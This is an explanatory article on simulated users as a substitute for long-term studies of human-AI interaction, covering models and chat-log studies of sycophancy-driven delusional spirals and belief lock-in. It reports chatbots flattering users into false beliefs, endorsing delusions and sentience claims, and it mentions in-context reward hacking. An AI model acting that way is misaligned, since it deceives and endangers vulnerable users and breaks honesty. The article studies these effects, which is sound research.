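# Simulated users as a fast substitute for long-term studies of human-AI interaction

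## What are simulated users, and how do they compress months of interaction?

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with the AI assistant under study. The program is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instructed to write what a particular person would write, such as a retired teacher who sleeps badly or a student who thinks his landlord is spying on him. Because neither program needs breaks between conversations, they can complete as many in an afternoon as a person would have in two months.

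Developers have long used simulated users to test quickly whether a system completes a task. Researchers now also use them for the harder task of studying effects on people that seem to build up over weeks or months of using an assistant. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into social and emotional effects (loneliness, dependence), cognitive effects (skills that fade because the assistant does the work), changes in belief, and clinical harm. Researchers usually look for such effects with a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over weeks, months or years. They use simulation to try to get some of the answer sooner.

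### Why long-term effects are slow to study

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The participants produced more than 300,000 messages. Although four weeks is long for this field, it is short for studying long-term effects, and the researchers warn that it may miss slower ones. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain changes that all the participants shared.

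A long-term study has to recruit participants and keep them until the end. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025), an overview, lists recruiting enough representative users as a persistent obstacle to user studies, especially for universities and small companies. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the 28-day trial, counted participants as having finished if they completed every survey, never went more than three days without filling in the daily questionnaire, and had at least ten conversations. The last requirement was lenient, since participants were supposed to have a conversation every day.

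Some participants drop out of long studies. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 28 of 183 participants dropped out of a 21-day trial, most of them before the second weekly survey. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that 18 people did not finish six weeks with an exercise-coaching chatbot, possibly because the chatbot repeated itself. Dropout is most harmful to a study when it differs between the groups. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a study of what happens when people stop using AI assistants, 85.9 percent of the treatment group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent of the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but after uneven dropout the people who remain may no longer be alike, and correcting for this statistically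 requires an assumption about why the others left.

Some long-term studies would be unethical even with unlimited funding. A researcher who suspects that a certain style of flattery feeds delusions cannot assign vulnerable people to two months of it. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk differently when they know someone is logging their conversations, and that companies privately hold most long-term records of natural conversations.

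Meanwhile, the assistant changes. Balog notes that usage logs describe only the version of the system that was running when users produced them, and the same is true of trials. A team that spends three months on recruitment, six on the trial and three on the analysis will publish a finding about a model that its developer may have replaced by then. Testing whether the finding holds for the successor would take another year.

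Research on persuasion shows how these pressures affect what gets measured. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work from January 2022 to October 2025, found that nearly all experiments tested people's opinions immediately after they had read the AI's message or talked with it. The survey calls later follow-ups "rare". One team contacted people again 10 days and two months after a conversation about a conspiracy theory, and others went back after a month or five weeks. Most of these follow-ups measure how long the effect of a single encounter lasts. Only two come close to studying continued use: a five-week trial of an app against excessive phone use and a three-week trial of a mindfulness companion. The survey screened only the 250 search results ranked most relevant, so it may have missed some studies, but this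 is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

### What changes during a long relationship with an assistant

The smallest unit of a simulation is a round, which consists of one exchange between the user and the assistant and any update to the user's state that follows. A session is a group of rounds that represents one sitting, such as one day's use. Three distinct things can change over many sessions.

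A user's beliefs, mood, habits and trust in the assistant can all change. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the user's goals, which most tests of assistants treat as fixed, can change too. A belief shift is the change in a stated belief, or in the user's confidence in it, between two measurements.

An assistant's behavior can change as its context changes, even though its weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. The context is the text the model is given when it writes a reply, which is the conversation so far and any notes the product has saved from earlier sessions. An assistant with notes from forty sessions with a worried user will answer her differently from one with no notes about her. If the context also includes scores or reactions, the assistant can raise its score over successive rounds in ways its designers did not want. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

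Retraining changes the model's weights. A developer collects ratings or conversations, trains the model on them and releases a new version. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) attributes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy, to this process, because people often rate agreeable answers highly and the model learns to give more of them.

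Two update rules describe the loop while the weights stay fixed. Let $x_t$ be the user's state before round $t$ and $c_t$ the assistant's context. The simulated user writes a message $m_t$ that depends on $x_t$. The assistant writes a reply $r_t$ that depends on $c_t$ and $m_t$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, m_t, r_t)$$

$$c_{t+1} = G(c_t, m_t, r_t)$$

$F$ describes how the exchange changes the user. $G$ appends the new messages to the context during a session, and between sessions it clears the conversation and keeps only the saved notes. Together the rules form a feedback loop, in which the assistant's output changes the user or the world and that change alters the assistant's next output. The reply $r_t$ changes $x_{t+1}$, so the user writes a different $m_{t+1}$, which the assistant answers in its next reply. Retraining would add a rule for updating the weights, which would apply much less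 often, perhaps once in several thousand conversations.

### Users made of equations and users made of language

Simulators differ most in $F$. Simulating users is an older idea than chatbots. Balog recounts that researchers on search engines and recommender systems predicted clicks and new queries, either with rules and small probability models that are easy to interpret, or with neural networks that fit recorded behaviour more closely but are harder to interpret. The general problem is still to choose the user's next action given the task, the system, the person and the history so far.

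The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model is among the easiest to interpret. She is uncertain whether one claim is true or false and starts at even odds. In each round, she voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence and chooses what to report, either impartially or to please her. She then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With their numbers, a user who takes the chatbot to be impartial multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each reply that favours one side. Twelve more replies for the false side than for the true side therefore take her from even odds to more than 99 percent confidence in a falsehood. The model leaves out tiredness, pride and wording, so if a spiral appears, the reader can trace it to the arithmetic.

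A language model can play a user who argues back in sentences. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents*, Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues (2025) had one language model urge another to eat less meat. The listener's attitude responds in ways that emerge from the model's training on human text, not from a formula someone wrote, so $F$ is whatever the model does when it reads the transcript so far. Some builders only prompt a general model to play the user, while others train one for the part. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) gives examples of both, from a model told to act like an expert to one that learned from real sessions how people open a conversation, follow up and decide to stop.

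A simulated user built from equations shows exactly what follows from a stated assumption, but not whether people satisfy that assumption. One built on a language model can exchange text with real assistants, but the process by which its opinions change is hidden, and Ahnert and colleagues concede that it may also have the agreeableness that developers train into chatbots. Fidelity is how closely simulated users match real ones on a stated measure. Noels and colleagues cite a case where fidelity was poor. Simulations predicted that personalised chatbots would lead people to behave in greener ways, but the real participants did not change their behaviour.

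### Building a simulation of many rounds

Suppose a team wants to know whether an assistant strengthens a user's doubtful health belief over two months. One of the team's simulated users is Ruth, 58, a retired teacher who half believes that a magnesium supplement will cure her insomnia.

A simulated user starts with a persona, which describes the age, views, history and personality of the person the language model will play. Ahnert and colleagues used two personas. They expected one, a progressive, well-paid younger woman in the city, to be easy to persuade, and the other, a conservative older man with a low income in the countryside, to be hard to persuade. Attitude and intention correlated at 0.96 in the results, far more neatly than in real survey data, and the team suspected that the polarised personas were the cause. For long runs, it also helps to separate a user's lasting traits from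 temporary circumstances. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots, puts motives and communication style in the persona and the occasion for the conversation in a separate scenario. Ruth's persona then stays the same for sixty days while the scenario changes from a bad night to an article she has read.

Next the team needs her starting belief. If she is simulated with equations, this is one number. If she is simulated with a language model, the team can write "you are about 40 percent sure" into the persona, but the model may still answer 55 when asked. The team should therefore record the belief it reports before the first round and measure any shift from that value.

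Memory needs careful handling because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. For Ruth to remember something on day 30, the program has to include it in the text it gives the model. The assistant needs its own separate store, since a product's saved notes on a person differ from that person's memories. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of keeping such a history by simulating sixty days of work and daily life for ten people, without an assistant. When the model was given the full history and asked for the next day, an automated judge marked 73.5 percent of the actions as near-duplicates of others. A running summary plus the last three days gave 71 percent. The paper's own system, which keeps a structured record of each person's goals, plans and knowledge and updates it after every action, gave 22.3 percent. Each method was run only once, so the exact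 gaps may not hold, but there is a clear risk that a simulated user will repeat nearly the same day, which can't stand in for two months of use.

The simulated user is updated after each round. In the simplest design the update is implicit, because the transcript has grown by two messages and the model reads the longer text next time. Other designs add an explicit step. Ahnert and colleagues had each agent reflect privately on the emotions the conversation had stirred, the values it had challenged and the questions that remained, and then write its reply with that reflection in view. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has the simulated user draft a plan before every message and keeps the plan out of the conversation, so the assistant sees only the message.

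Then someone has to ask Ruth what she believes. Asking a real person every evening how sure she is about magnesium could change her belief, since she may start to doubt it or become more certain. In a simulation, the program can copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy, record the answer and delete the copy, so the question doesn't affect the main conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) does this with yes-or-no questions. Instead of using a written answer, it subtracts the model's probability of "no" from its probability of "yes", which gives a belief score from −1 to +1. Ahnert and colleagues let their agents "forget" the questionnaire for the same reason.

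Since the question takes so little effort to ask, the team can ask it after every round. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) argues that measurements before and after a conversation can show that persuasion occurred but not how belief changed along the way. In the meat study, for example, the persona who was hard to persuade became less willing to cut down over the first rounds, and his willingness rose again only after about the third. If the team later compares Ruth with people who had to answer after every turn, the two will differ in one respect, because answering influenced those people but the side branch keeps it from influencing Ruth.

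A single trajectory proves little without a control condition, a matching set of runs in which the suspected cause is absent. Chandra and colleagues used two control chatbots. One was always impartial, and the other made false claims at random, regardless of what the user had just said. The second kept the falsehoods but removed the feedback loop. Comparing the flattering chatbot only with the impartial one would not have shown whether flattery or falsehood caused the effect. For Ruth, the team would run the same persona, with the same starting belief and daily scenarios, against a second assistant that differs in one respect.

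Finally, the team repeats everything, because language models choose their words partly at random and one early remark can change the rest of a conversation. Ahnert and colleagues simulated 200 conversations per persona and took ten separate answers to each questionnaire. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) ran ten simulations per task and found that a model trained to play users produced more varied conversations than GPT-4o in the same role, so the variation between runs depends partly on which model plays the user. Two hundred runs of Ruth show how much chance affects her results, but they all simulate one person, so a claim about people needs many personas.

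### What two months cost

A hypothetical study with 500 simulated users, each with 60 daily sessions of 10 exchanges, would produce 500 × 60 × 10 = 300,000 exchanges. At two or more messages per exchange, that is at least 600,000 messages. Fang's trial, with nearly twice as many people, produced a little over 300,000 messages in four weeks. If each exchange takes 20 seconds, including the update and the belief question, simulating one user's two months takes 600 × 20 = 12,000 seconds, or 200 minutes.

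Running the 500 users one after another would take about 69 days, which saves no time. The compression comes from running them in parallel. The study takes about 17 hours with capacity for 100 users at a time, and 200 minutes with capacity for all 500. Renting more machines cannot shorten it further, because Ruth's second message depends on the reply to her first. Testing two assistants with five repetitions each would multiply the bill by ten but, given enough machines, would not make the study take longer.

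Gong and colleagues estimated that simulating seven days with their ten characters cost $6.83 and took 71 minutes. The simulation covered 420 actions, at about 1.6 cents each. If an exchange with an assistant cost the same, 300,000 exchanges would cost roughly $4,900. A rival simulator that they ran from the same starting point cost $102.69, about 15 times as much, so the simulator's design can affect the cost more than the number of users does.

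Much of the computation goes into rereading the conversation. If each exchange adds 300 tokens (the word fragments in which language models count text) and the model rereads the whole history each time, Ruth's simulator alone reads some 54 million tokens over 600 exchanges. Clearing the conversation every night and keeping a 2,000-token note cuts this to about 2 million. That saving pushes designers towards summaries, which then determine what Ruth remembers. Users made of equations have no text to reread, so Chandra and colleagues could run 100 rounds in each of 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. In the meat study, by contrast, 400 five-round conversations with three language models took about 70 hours on two of the same type of processor.

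Most published studies that use language models as simulated users are far shorter than the invented study. ImpactBench stops at six turns and the meat study at five rounds. Mitchell and colleagues note that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and tend to produce unrealistic stories when they run longer. Developers have begun to aim for longer simulations. *LifeSim* (2026) gives its simulated users demographic traits, lasting preferences and a long-term belief state, and tests assistants across 1,200 scenarios.

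### What the computer does not compress

All these figures cover only exchanges. Over two months, a person also sleeps about sixty nights, forgets a good deal, spends time with other people, and lives through events in the world, all outside the chat. Ruth starts simulated day 2 seconds after day 1 ends, in the same state, with "the next morning" written at the top of her instructions.

Mitchell and colleagues explain why a label may not be enough. Someone who brings up dark thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring a topic, but someone who does so once a week for ten weeks may be in danger. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, and language models are poor at reasoning about elapsed time even when given the dates. In early versions of Gong and colleagues' work, characters finished months of research within days, partly because the model tended to let every step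 succeed. The team had to break long goals into tasks that fit the hours available and draw outcomes at random from a range that included failures.

They also added outside events that no character had caused, such as a concert or a new scientific paper. A study of assistants could do the same by giving Ruth a sister who thinks that magnesium is nonsense, or a doctor's appointment in week five. Each addition fills a gap in the simulation but relies on a guess, for example about how often the sister would speak up and how much her opinion would matter.

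Forgetting shows how much such a guess can change the results. Suppose each daily session raises Ruth's confidence by one point out of 100. If nothing fades, she gains 60 points in two months. If she keeps 98 percent of the accumulated gain from each day to the next, she gains about 35. If she keeps 90 percent, she levels off at a gain of 10. The conversations could be identical in all three cases. A team whose simulator carries Ruth's confidence unchanged from one day to the next has assumed the first case, perhaps without meaning to.

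## Can a chatbot and a simulated user push each other towards a false belief?

If a user's confidence carries over from one exchange to the next, a chatbot that agrees with her can make her a little more confident each time, and her firmer messages can draw firmer agreement. Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. Two of the team had seen a similar pattern in British clinics, among patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The team acknowledges that causes are hard to infer from individual case reports, and it added a simulation.

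### Three hundred conversations about a missed lunch

Separate instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the chatbot and the user. The simulated user's persona varied in how paranoid it was at the start. Every conversation opened with the same message, in which the user says the team went to lunch without them, suspects this was deliberate, and half admits to overthinking it. The two then talked for ten turns.

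The team also wrote six personas for the chatbot, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. These were meant to imitate habits that a chatbot might pick up over a long history with a user. With this shortcut, the instructions set the chatbot's manner from the first turn, so the simulation doesn't show a neutral chatbot turning into a paranoid one over months.

Each pairing of a user persona with a chatbot persona produced ten conversations. The 300 conversations therefore came from 30 pairings, which means there were five user personas if each met all six chatbots. Another instance of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every user and chatbot utterance from 1 to 10. The team used these ratings to calculate an amplification score for each pairing (the final rating minus the first) and to fit time-lagged regressions.

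A time-lagged regression predicts one speaker's rating from the other speaker's rating one utterance earlier. For the user, it looks roughly like this:

$$u_t = \beta\,c_{t-1} + \rho\,u_{\text{prev}} + \text{(pairing, position in the conversation)} + \text{error}$$

Here $u_t$ is the paranoia in the user's message, $c_{t-1}$ is the paranoia in the chatbot's preceding reply, and $u_{\text{prev}}$ is the user's previous rating. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.374. In the matching regression for the chatbot, the estimate of the user's influence on it was 0.450. Both had p-values below 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

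### What the two coefficients mean

If the coefficients are in rating points, the regression predicts that the user's next message will be about 1.1 points (3 × 0.374) more paranoid after a chatbot reply that scored 7 than after one that scored 4. This comparison assumes the same pairing, the same point in the conversation, and the same previous rating for the user. A three-point difference in the user's message predicts a difference of about 1.35 points in the chatbot's reply.

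A positive coefficient does not by itself mean that paranoia rises. It works downwards too, since a calm reply predicts a calmer user. Whether a pair spirals upwards also depends on how much of their own earlier paranoia the speakers carry forward. Call these shares $\rho_u$ and $\rho_c$. In a linear loop of this kind, a disturbance grows only if

$$(1-\rho_u)(1-\rho_c) < 0.374 \times 0.450 \approx 0.168$$

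If both speakers carry forward half, the left side is 0.25 and a sudden fright fades. At 70 percent, the left side falls to 0.09 and the fright grows until the ratings reach the top of the scale. The article reports the two cross-influences but not the carry-over, so evidence that the ratings climb has to come from the amplification scores. The article's example is one pairing whose conversation became more paranoid.

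The order of messages rules out some explanations, since a user's message can't have caused the reply before it. But both speakers read the same transcript, so an earlier remark could raise both speakers' ratings even if neither was responding to the other's latest message. A simulation allows a stronger test, because the team could copy a conversation at turn five, give one copy a calm reply and the other a suspicious one, and compare the user's next messages. Assigning different personas to the chatbot is a cruder version of the same experiment.

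Even that test would leave a problem, because one model wrote both parts and graded them. Language models tend to continue a text in keeping with what precedes it, so when the simulated user grows more suspicious after a suspicious reply, the model may only be matching the tone. The ratings also measure how paranoid the words are, and people don't always write what they believe. Any oddity in how GPT-4o-mini rates paranoia would affect both sides of the regression.

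Dohnány and colleagues concede that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking. They make a stronger claim about the chatbot's side of the loop, where GPT-4o-mini adapted to the user's paranoia in unhelpful ways. The 0.450 is therefore more useful than the 0.374, because it measures how a language model responds to paranoid messages, which people do send to chatbots. The 0.374 is a substitute for a human reaction, which the study did not measure.

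### A user who reasons correctly

Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't use language. The user voices an opinion, the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports something, and the user updates her belief. Their example uses the false claim that vaccines are dangerous. Each piece of evidence points towards "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.

Let $p_t$ be her probability for the falsehood before round $t$. She takes the chatbot to be impartial, so after a reply that points towards "dangerous" she calculates

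$$p_{t+1} = \frac{\tfrac{3}{5}\,p_t}{\tfrac{3}{5}\,p_t + \tfrac{2}{5}\,(1-p_t)}$$

If she starts at 0.5, the first reply raises her belief to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. A second reply on the same side raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, while a reply on the other side would have returned it to 0.50. These updates are correct as long as the replies are honest reports.

The sycophancy parameter, $\pi$, is the probability that a reply is not an honest report. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot sends whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, true or false. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. She voices the falsehood with probability $p_t$, and an honest reply points towards it 40 percent of the time, so the chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is

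$$\pi\,p_t + (1-\pi)\times 0.4$$

With $\pi = 0.8$, that chance is 48 percent when she is undecided, 56 percent after one reply for the false side, and 63 percent after two. It rises because her belief affects what she says, which affects how the chatbot replies. The table gives the same calculation for the impartial chatbot, the control that invents claims at random, and a flatterer that may use only true facts.

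| Her belief in the falsehood | Impartial | Random inventions, $\pi$ = 0.8 | Flatterer free to invent, $\pi$ = 0.8 | Flatterer limited to true facts, $\pi$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 48% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 56% | 44% |
| 69% | 40% | 48% | 63% | 47% |
| 99% | 40% | 48% | 87% | 59% |

*Chance that the next reply supports the falsehood, calculated from the model's settings.*

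Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as a user reaching at least 99 percent confidence in the falsehood at any point in 100 rounds. They include users who later recover, because a user might already have cancelled her vaccination. They tested values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

With the impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare. The standard formula for a random walk gives a probability of $(2/3)^{12}$, or less than 0.8%, even if the conversation never ended. With $\pi$ at 1, half the conversations spiralled, because the replies contained no information about vaccines and the user was equally likely to settle on the truth or the falsehood. At every setting above zero, including 0.1, the flatterer caused significantly more spirals than the impartial chatbot. It also caused more than the control that invented claims at random, so falsehoods alone do not explain the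 effect.

The result depends heavily on the user's initial belief. With $\pi$ at 0.8, most replies favour the falsehood only once her belief in it passes 52.5 percent. If she starts at 10 percent, 16 percent of replies would support it, and the sycophantic chatbot would mostly make her surer of the truth. Chandra and colleagues mention that a prior closer to the truth lowers the rate of spirals in every case without changing which chatbot is worse. But the beliefs that prompted their paper are far-fetched. Eugene Torres, an accountant, became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, and few people start at even odds on that. The model is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion grows stronger than how it begins.

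### Two remedies that help without curing

To test whether it would help to stop the chatbot from making things up, Chandra and colleagues limited the sycophantic chatbot to reporting one of two real pieces of evidence. When the user voices the falsehood, the chatbot reports evidence for it if at least one piece favours it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she voices the truth, it reports misleading evidence only if both pieces mislead, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. For an undecided user these average out to 0.40, the same as with an impartial chatbot, but misleading evidence becomes more likely as she leans towards the falsehood. With $\pi$ at 0.8, the true facts she receives favour the falsehood more often than not once she is about 76 percent sure of it. Spirals were rarer than when the sycophantic chatbot could invent evidence, but even at $\pi$ = 0.1 they were significantly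 more common than with no sycophancy.

The other remedy is to warn the user. The informed user starts by treating every value of $\pi$ as equally likely and revises her estimate of it along with her belief about vaccines. Suppose she says in the first round that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot agrees. She gives even odds that this was flattery. She therefore expected agreement with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if they are safe. Her belief that they are dangerous rises from 50 percent to 0.8 / 1.5, or 53 percent, while the naive user's would have risen to 60 percent. If the chatbot had disagreed, she would have given the reply full weight, because a flattering reply would have agreed with her.

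The warning cut the rate of spirals at every setting, but for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5 the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. The rate fell from 0.6 upwards, since heavy flattery is easy to detect. When the remedies were combined, informed users were more vulnerable to the flatterer that told only the truth than to the one that invented things, probably because a biased selection of real facts is harder to spot. Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce sycophancy itself. They note that Torres and another man, Allan Brooks, came to suspect their chatbots of flattery and kept spiralling.

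They also call their ideal reasoner an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That doesn't follow for the naive user, who reasons perfectly but from a false premise about the chatbot. A stubborn person who ignores most of its replies would be safer. The argument is stronger for the informed user, who doesn't hold that false premise. But neither user can end the conversation or get information from anywhere else, so a real person with a sceptical sister has an advantage over both.

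### Where the designs differ

In the Bayesian model the truth is fixed, so the researchers can count errors. The missed-lunch simulation doesn't establish whether the team really left the user out, and if they did, some suspicion would be justified. The simulation measured rising paranoia, which counts as a false belief only if we assume it was unfounded.

The designs also differ in whether the user receives evidence that could correct a false belief. In the Bayesian model, the user gets new evidence every round, most of it pointing to the truth, and a flattering chatbot has to counteract it. The lunch conversations never introduce new evidence, such as a teammate's explanation that the table had only six seats. This probably makes it easier for suspicion to grow, though ten turns leave less time for that than 100 rounds do.

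Both simulated users adopt what the chatbot tells them, so it would be a mistake to count the two results as independent confirmations. In one case the researchers wrote this behavior into the update rule, and in the other it may come from a language model's tendency to stay consistent with its context. Only data from people can show how closely either resembles a person changing her mind.

### Nineteen real chat logs

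*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people with such experiences. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, could not easily be processed, or did not appear to show delusions. The remaining logs cover 19 people, one of whom had died by suicide, and contain 391,562 messages.

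The team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs and compared notes to develop 28 codes. These are labels for message content, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience or expressing suicidal thoughts. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. It matched the human majority 78 percent of the time on 560 messages that people also labelled.

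Most chatbot messages showed some mark of sycophancy, though the paper gives the share as more than 80 percent in one place and more than 70 percent in another. On average across participants, 65 percent of chatbot messages affirmed or encouraged the user, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. The figure for affirmation is more reliable. In the human check, a majority agreed with 15 of the 18 messages that the model had flagged as affirmation, but with only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for grand significance. If that second rate held for all flagged messages, the true share for grand significance would be nearer 12 percent, although 13 messages are too few to tell.

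These rates can't be used as a value for $\pi$, even though Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement of 50 to 70 percent across several leading models. This Bayesian parameter covers only replies chosen to support an opinion regardless of the truth, while Moore and colleagues also count replies that merely sum up what the user said, which make up 36 percent of chatbot messages.

The logs fit the general picture of a chatbot that validates a user's false beliefs, but they include things that neither simulation models. All 19 users at some point wrote as if the chatbot were sentient. The Bayesian user asks about a fact outside the conversation, which the chatbot can only report on. When the question is whether the chatbot has feelings, the user may see its saying so as direct evidence. All 19 users also expressed affection or friendship for the chatbot. Conversations tended to continue more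 than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages, so attachment may affect the number of rounds, which both simulations fix in advance.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how users and chatbots influence each other, using logs from 19 people gathered through the same support group and press contacts. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. They estimated how strong the effect is and how quickly it fades separately for the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on their own later messages. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the logs much worse.

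As in the lunch simulation, influence ran both ways and was stronger from user to chatbot. At full strength, a delusional message from the chatbot multiplied the odds of one from the user by about 3.5. The user's effect on the chatbot was far larger at first but faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was greater. The chatbot also influenced itself more than either simulation would have suggested. That effect took about two and a half of its turns to halve and, averaged over the conversations, was larger than the user's effect on themselves or either party's effect on the other. The flatterer in the Bayesian model would switch to supporting the truth as soon as the simulated user voiced it, whereas the chatbots in the logs tended to continue as before. They endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages, compared with 15.3 percent for the users, so they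 were probably doing more than echoing the users.

Like the regressions in the lunch study, these estimates rely on the order of events, and Mehta and colleagues warn that an unmeasured cause could explain the apparent influence. For example, a week without sleep might make someone write stranger messages and draw stranger replies. The labelling could also create a false appearance of influence. The labelling model was given each message with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely to label an ambiguous message from the user as delusional.

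A larger limit is that the researchers collected logs only from people who came to harm. We can use the logs to measure how often chatbots flattered these people, but not to estimate what share of the people chatbots flatter become deluded. Chatbots affirmed the user in 65 percent of their messages in these logs. If they do the same with everyone, that figure doesn't distinguish the harmed users from the rest. If the figure for everyone else were 20 percent, the 65 percent would look far more suspicious. Moore and colleagues have no unharmed group for comparison, and they say their codes can't be used to tell delusional logs from ordinary ones.

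Researchers also can't tell from 19 volunteers how common such spirals are. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, and Dohnány and colleagues report that ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. That is about one documented case per 2.3 million users, but the 300 include only cases that reached one organisation, so the true number could be many times higher. To estimate the rate, researchers would need chat logs from users they had selected without knowing who had come to harm, and a measure of what those users believed before and after the chats.

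## Can the same loop narrow the beliefs of a whole population?

The loops described so far involve one user and one chatbot. But millions of people share the same assistant, and its developer may train the next version partly on what they write. An opinion can then pass from some users into the model and from the model to other users, who may mistake it for independent confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this process leads a population to settle on shared beliefs, some of them false, that new evidence can hardly change. The researchers call this lock-in and support the idea with a mathematical model, several simulations and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

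### How recycled opinions become confidence

In the model, one assistant and $N-1$ users estimate an unknown number. In each round, every participant takes a noisy measurement. Each participant averages their own measurements to form a private estimate, whose precision (one divided by its variance) grows steadily with each measurement. They then combine this estimate with what they receive from others to form an aggregate belief. Users receive only the assistant's aggregate belief, while the assistant receives the aggregate beliefs of all users.

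Two trust terms control the exchange. The assistant counts a fraction $\lambda_1$ of each user's reported precision, and each user counts a fraction $\lambda_2$ of the assistant's. A value of 0 means ignoring the other party, 1 means trusting it as much as oneself, and higher values mean trusting it more. If $p_t$ is the precision of a private estimate, $h_t$ that of a user's aggregate belief and $a_t$ that of the assistant's, then

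$$h_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\,a_t$$

$$a_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\,h_t$$

The users and the assistant both mistakenly treat information that includes their own earlier contributions as if it were all new. Suppose there are 100 users and both trust terms are 0.11. One unit of precision from each user becomes 100 × 0.11 = 11 units in the assistant, and each user then takes back 0.11 × 11 = 1.21 units. Everyone has become more confident, although this part of the calculation includes no new measurements. After 50 loops, the original unit has grown to almost 14,000, while the user's own measurements over those 100 rounds have added only 100. Later measurements therefore barely move the estimate, which stays near where the early ones happened to put it.

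Each trip multiplies the recycled precision by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the group converges on the true value if this product is at most 1, and has zero probability of doing so if it is above 1. In their numerical check, all 15 runs with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value. The theorem should be read as a claim about the aggregate belief, which is what the proof covers. The paper states it for the private estimate, but that can't be right, because an average of independent measurements approaches the truth whatever anyone else believes.

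The researchers call the condition weak because, with 100 users, each side only has to give what it hears a weight above 1/10. But this assumes the assistant adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged them instead, $\lambda_1$ would be 1/100 and the condition would become $\lambda_2 > 1$, so users would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. The researchers note that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows. With a single user, the condition is $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, so a user and an assistant who each discount the other can't lock in.

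Given double counting and enough trust, false convergence follows from the algebra. "False" here means any value other than the exact truth, however small the error. Whether people double-count an assistant's answers, and how heavily, is an empirical question. The model leaves out fact-checking, which Qiu and colleagues mention as a force against lock-in.

### Three simulations, from numbers to sentences

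Setup A still models the users as equations but replaces the assistant's formula with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model receives the users' numerical beliefs about an unknown quantity and outputs a combined belief, which the users update on using Bayes' rule. As in the formula version, the group became overconfident in a wrong value.

Setup B uses the same arrangement for opinions. Each user holds a probability that a statement is true, and the assistant reads these probabilities and broadcasts one of its own. For the statement "Barack Obama is a good president", beliefs started around a mean of 0.5, with a variance of 0.01, and converged at 0.89 with very high confidence. The paper gives no number of rounds for either setup. Because there is no agreed fact about whether Obama was a good president, the move to 0.89 can show growing agreement and confidence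 but not error.

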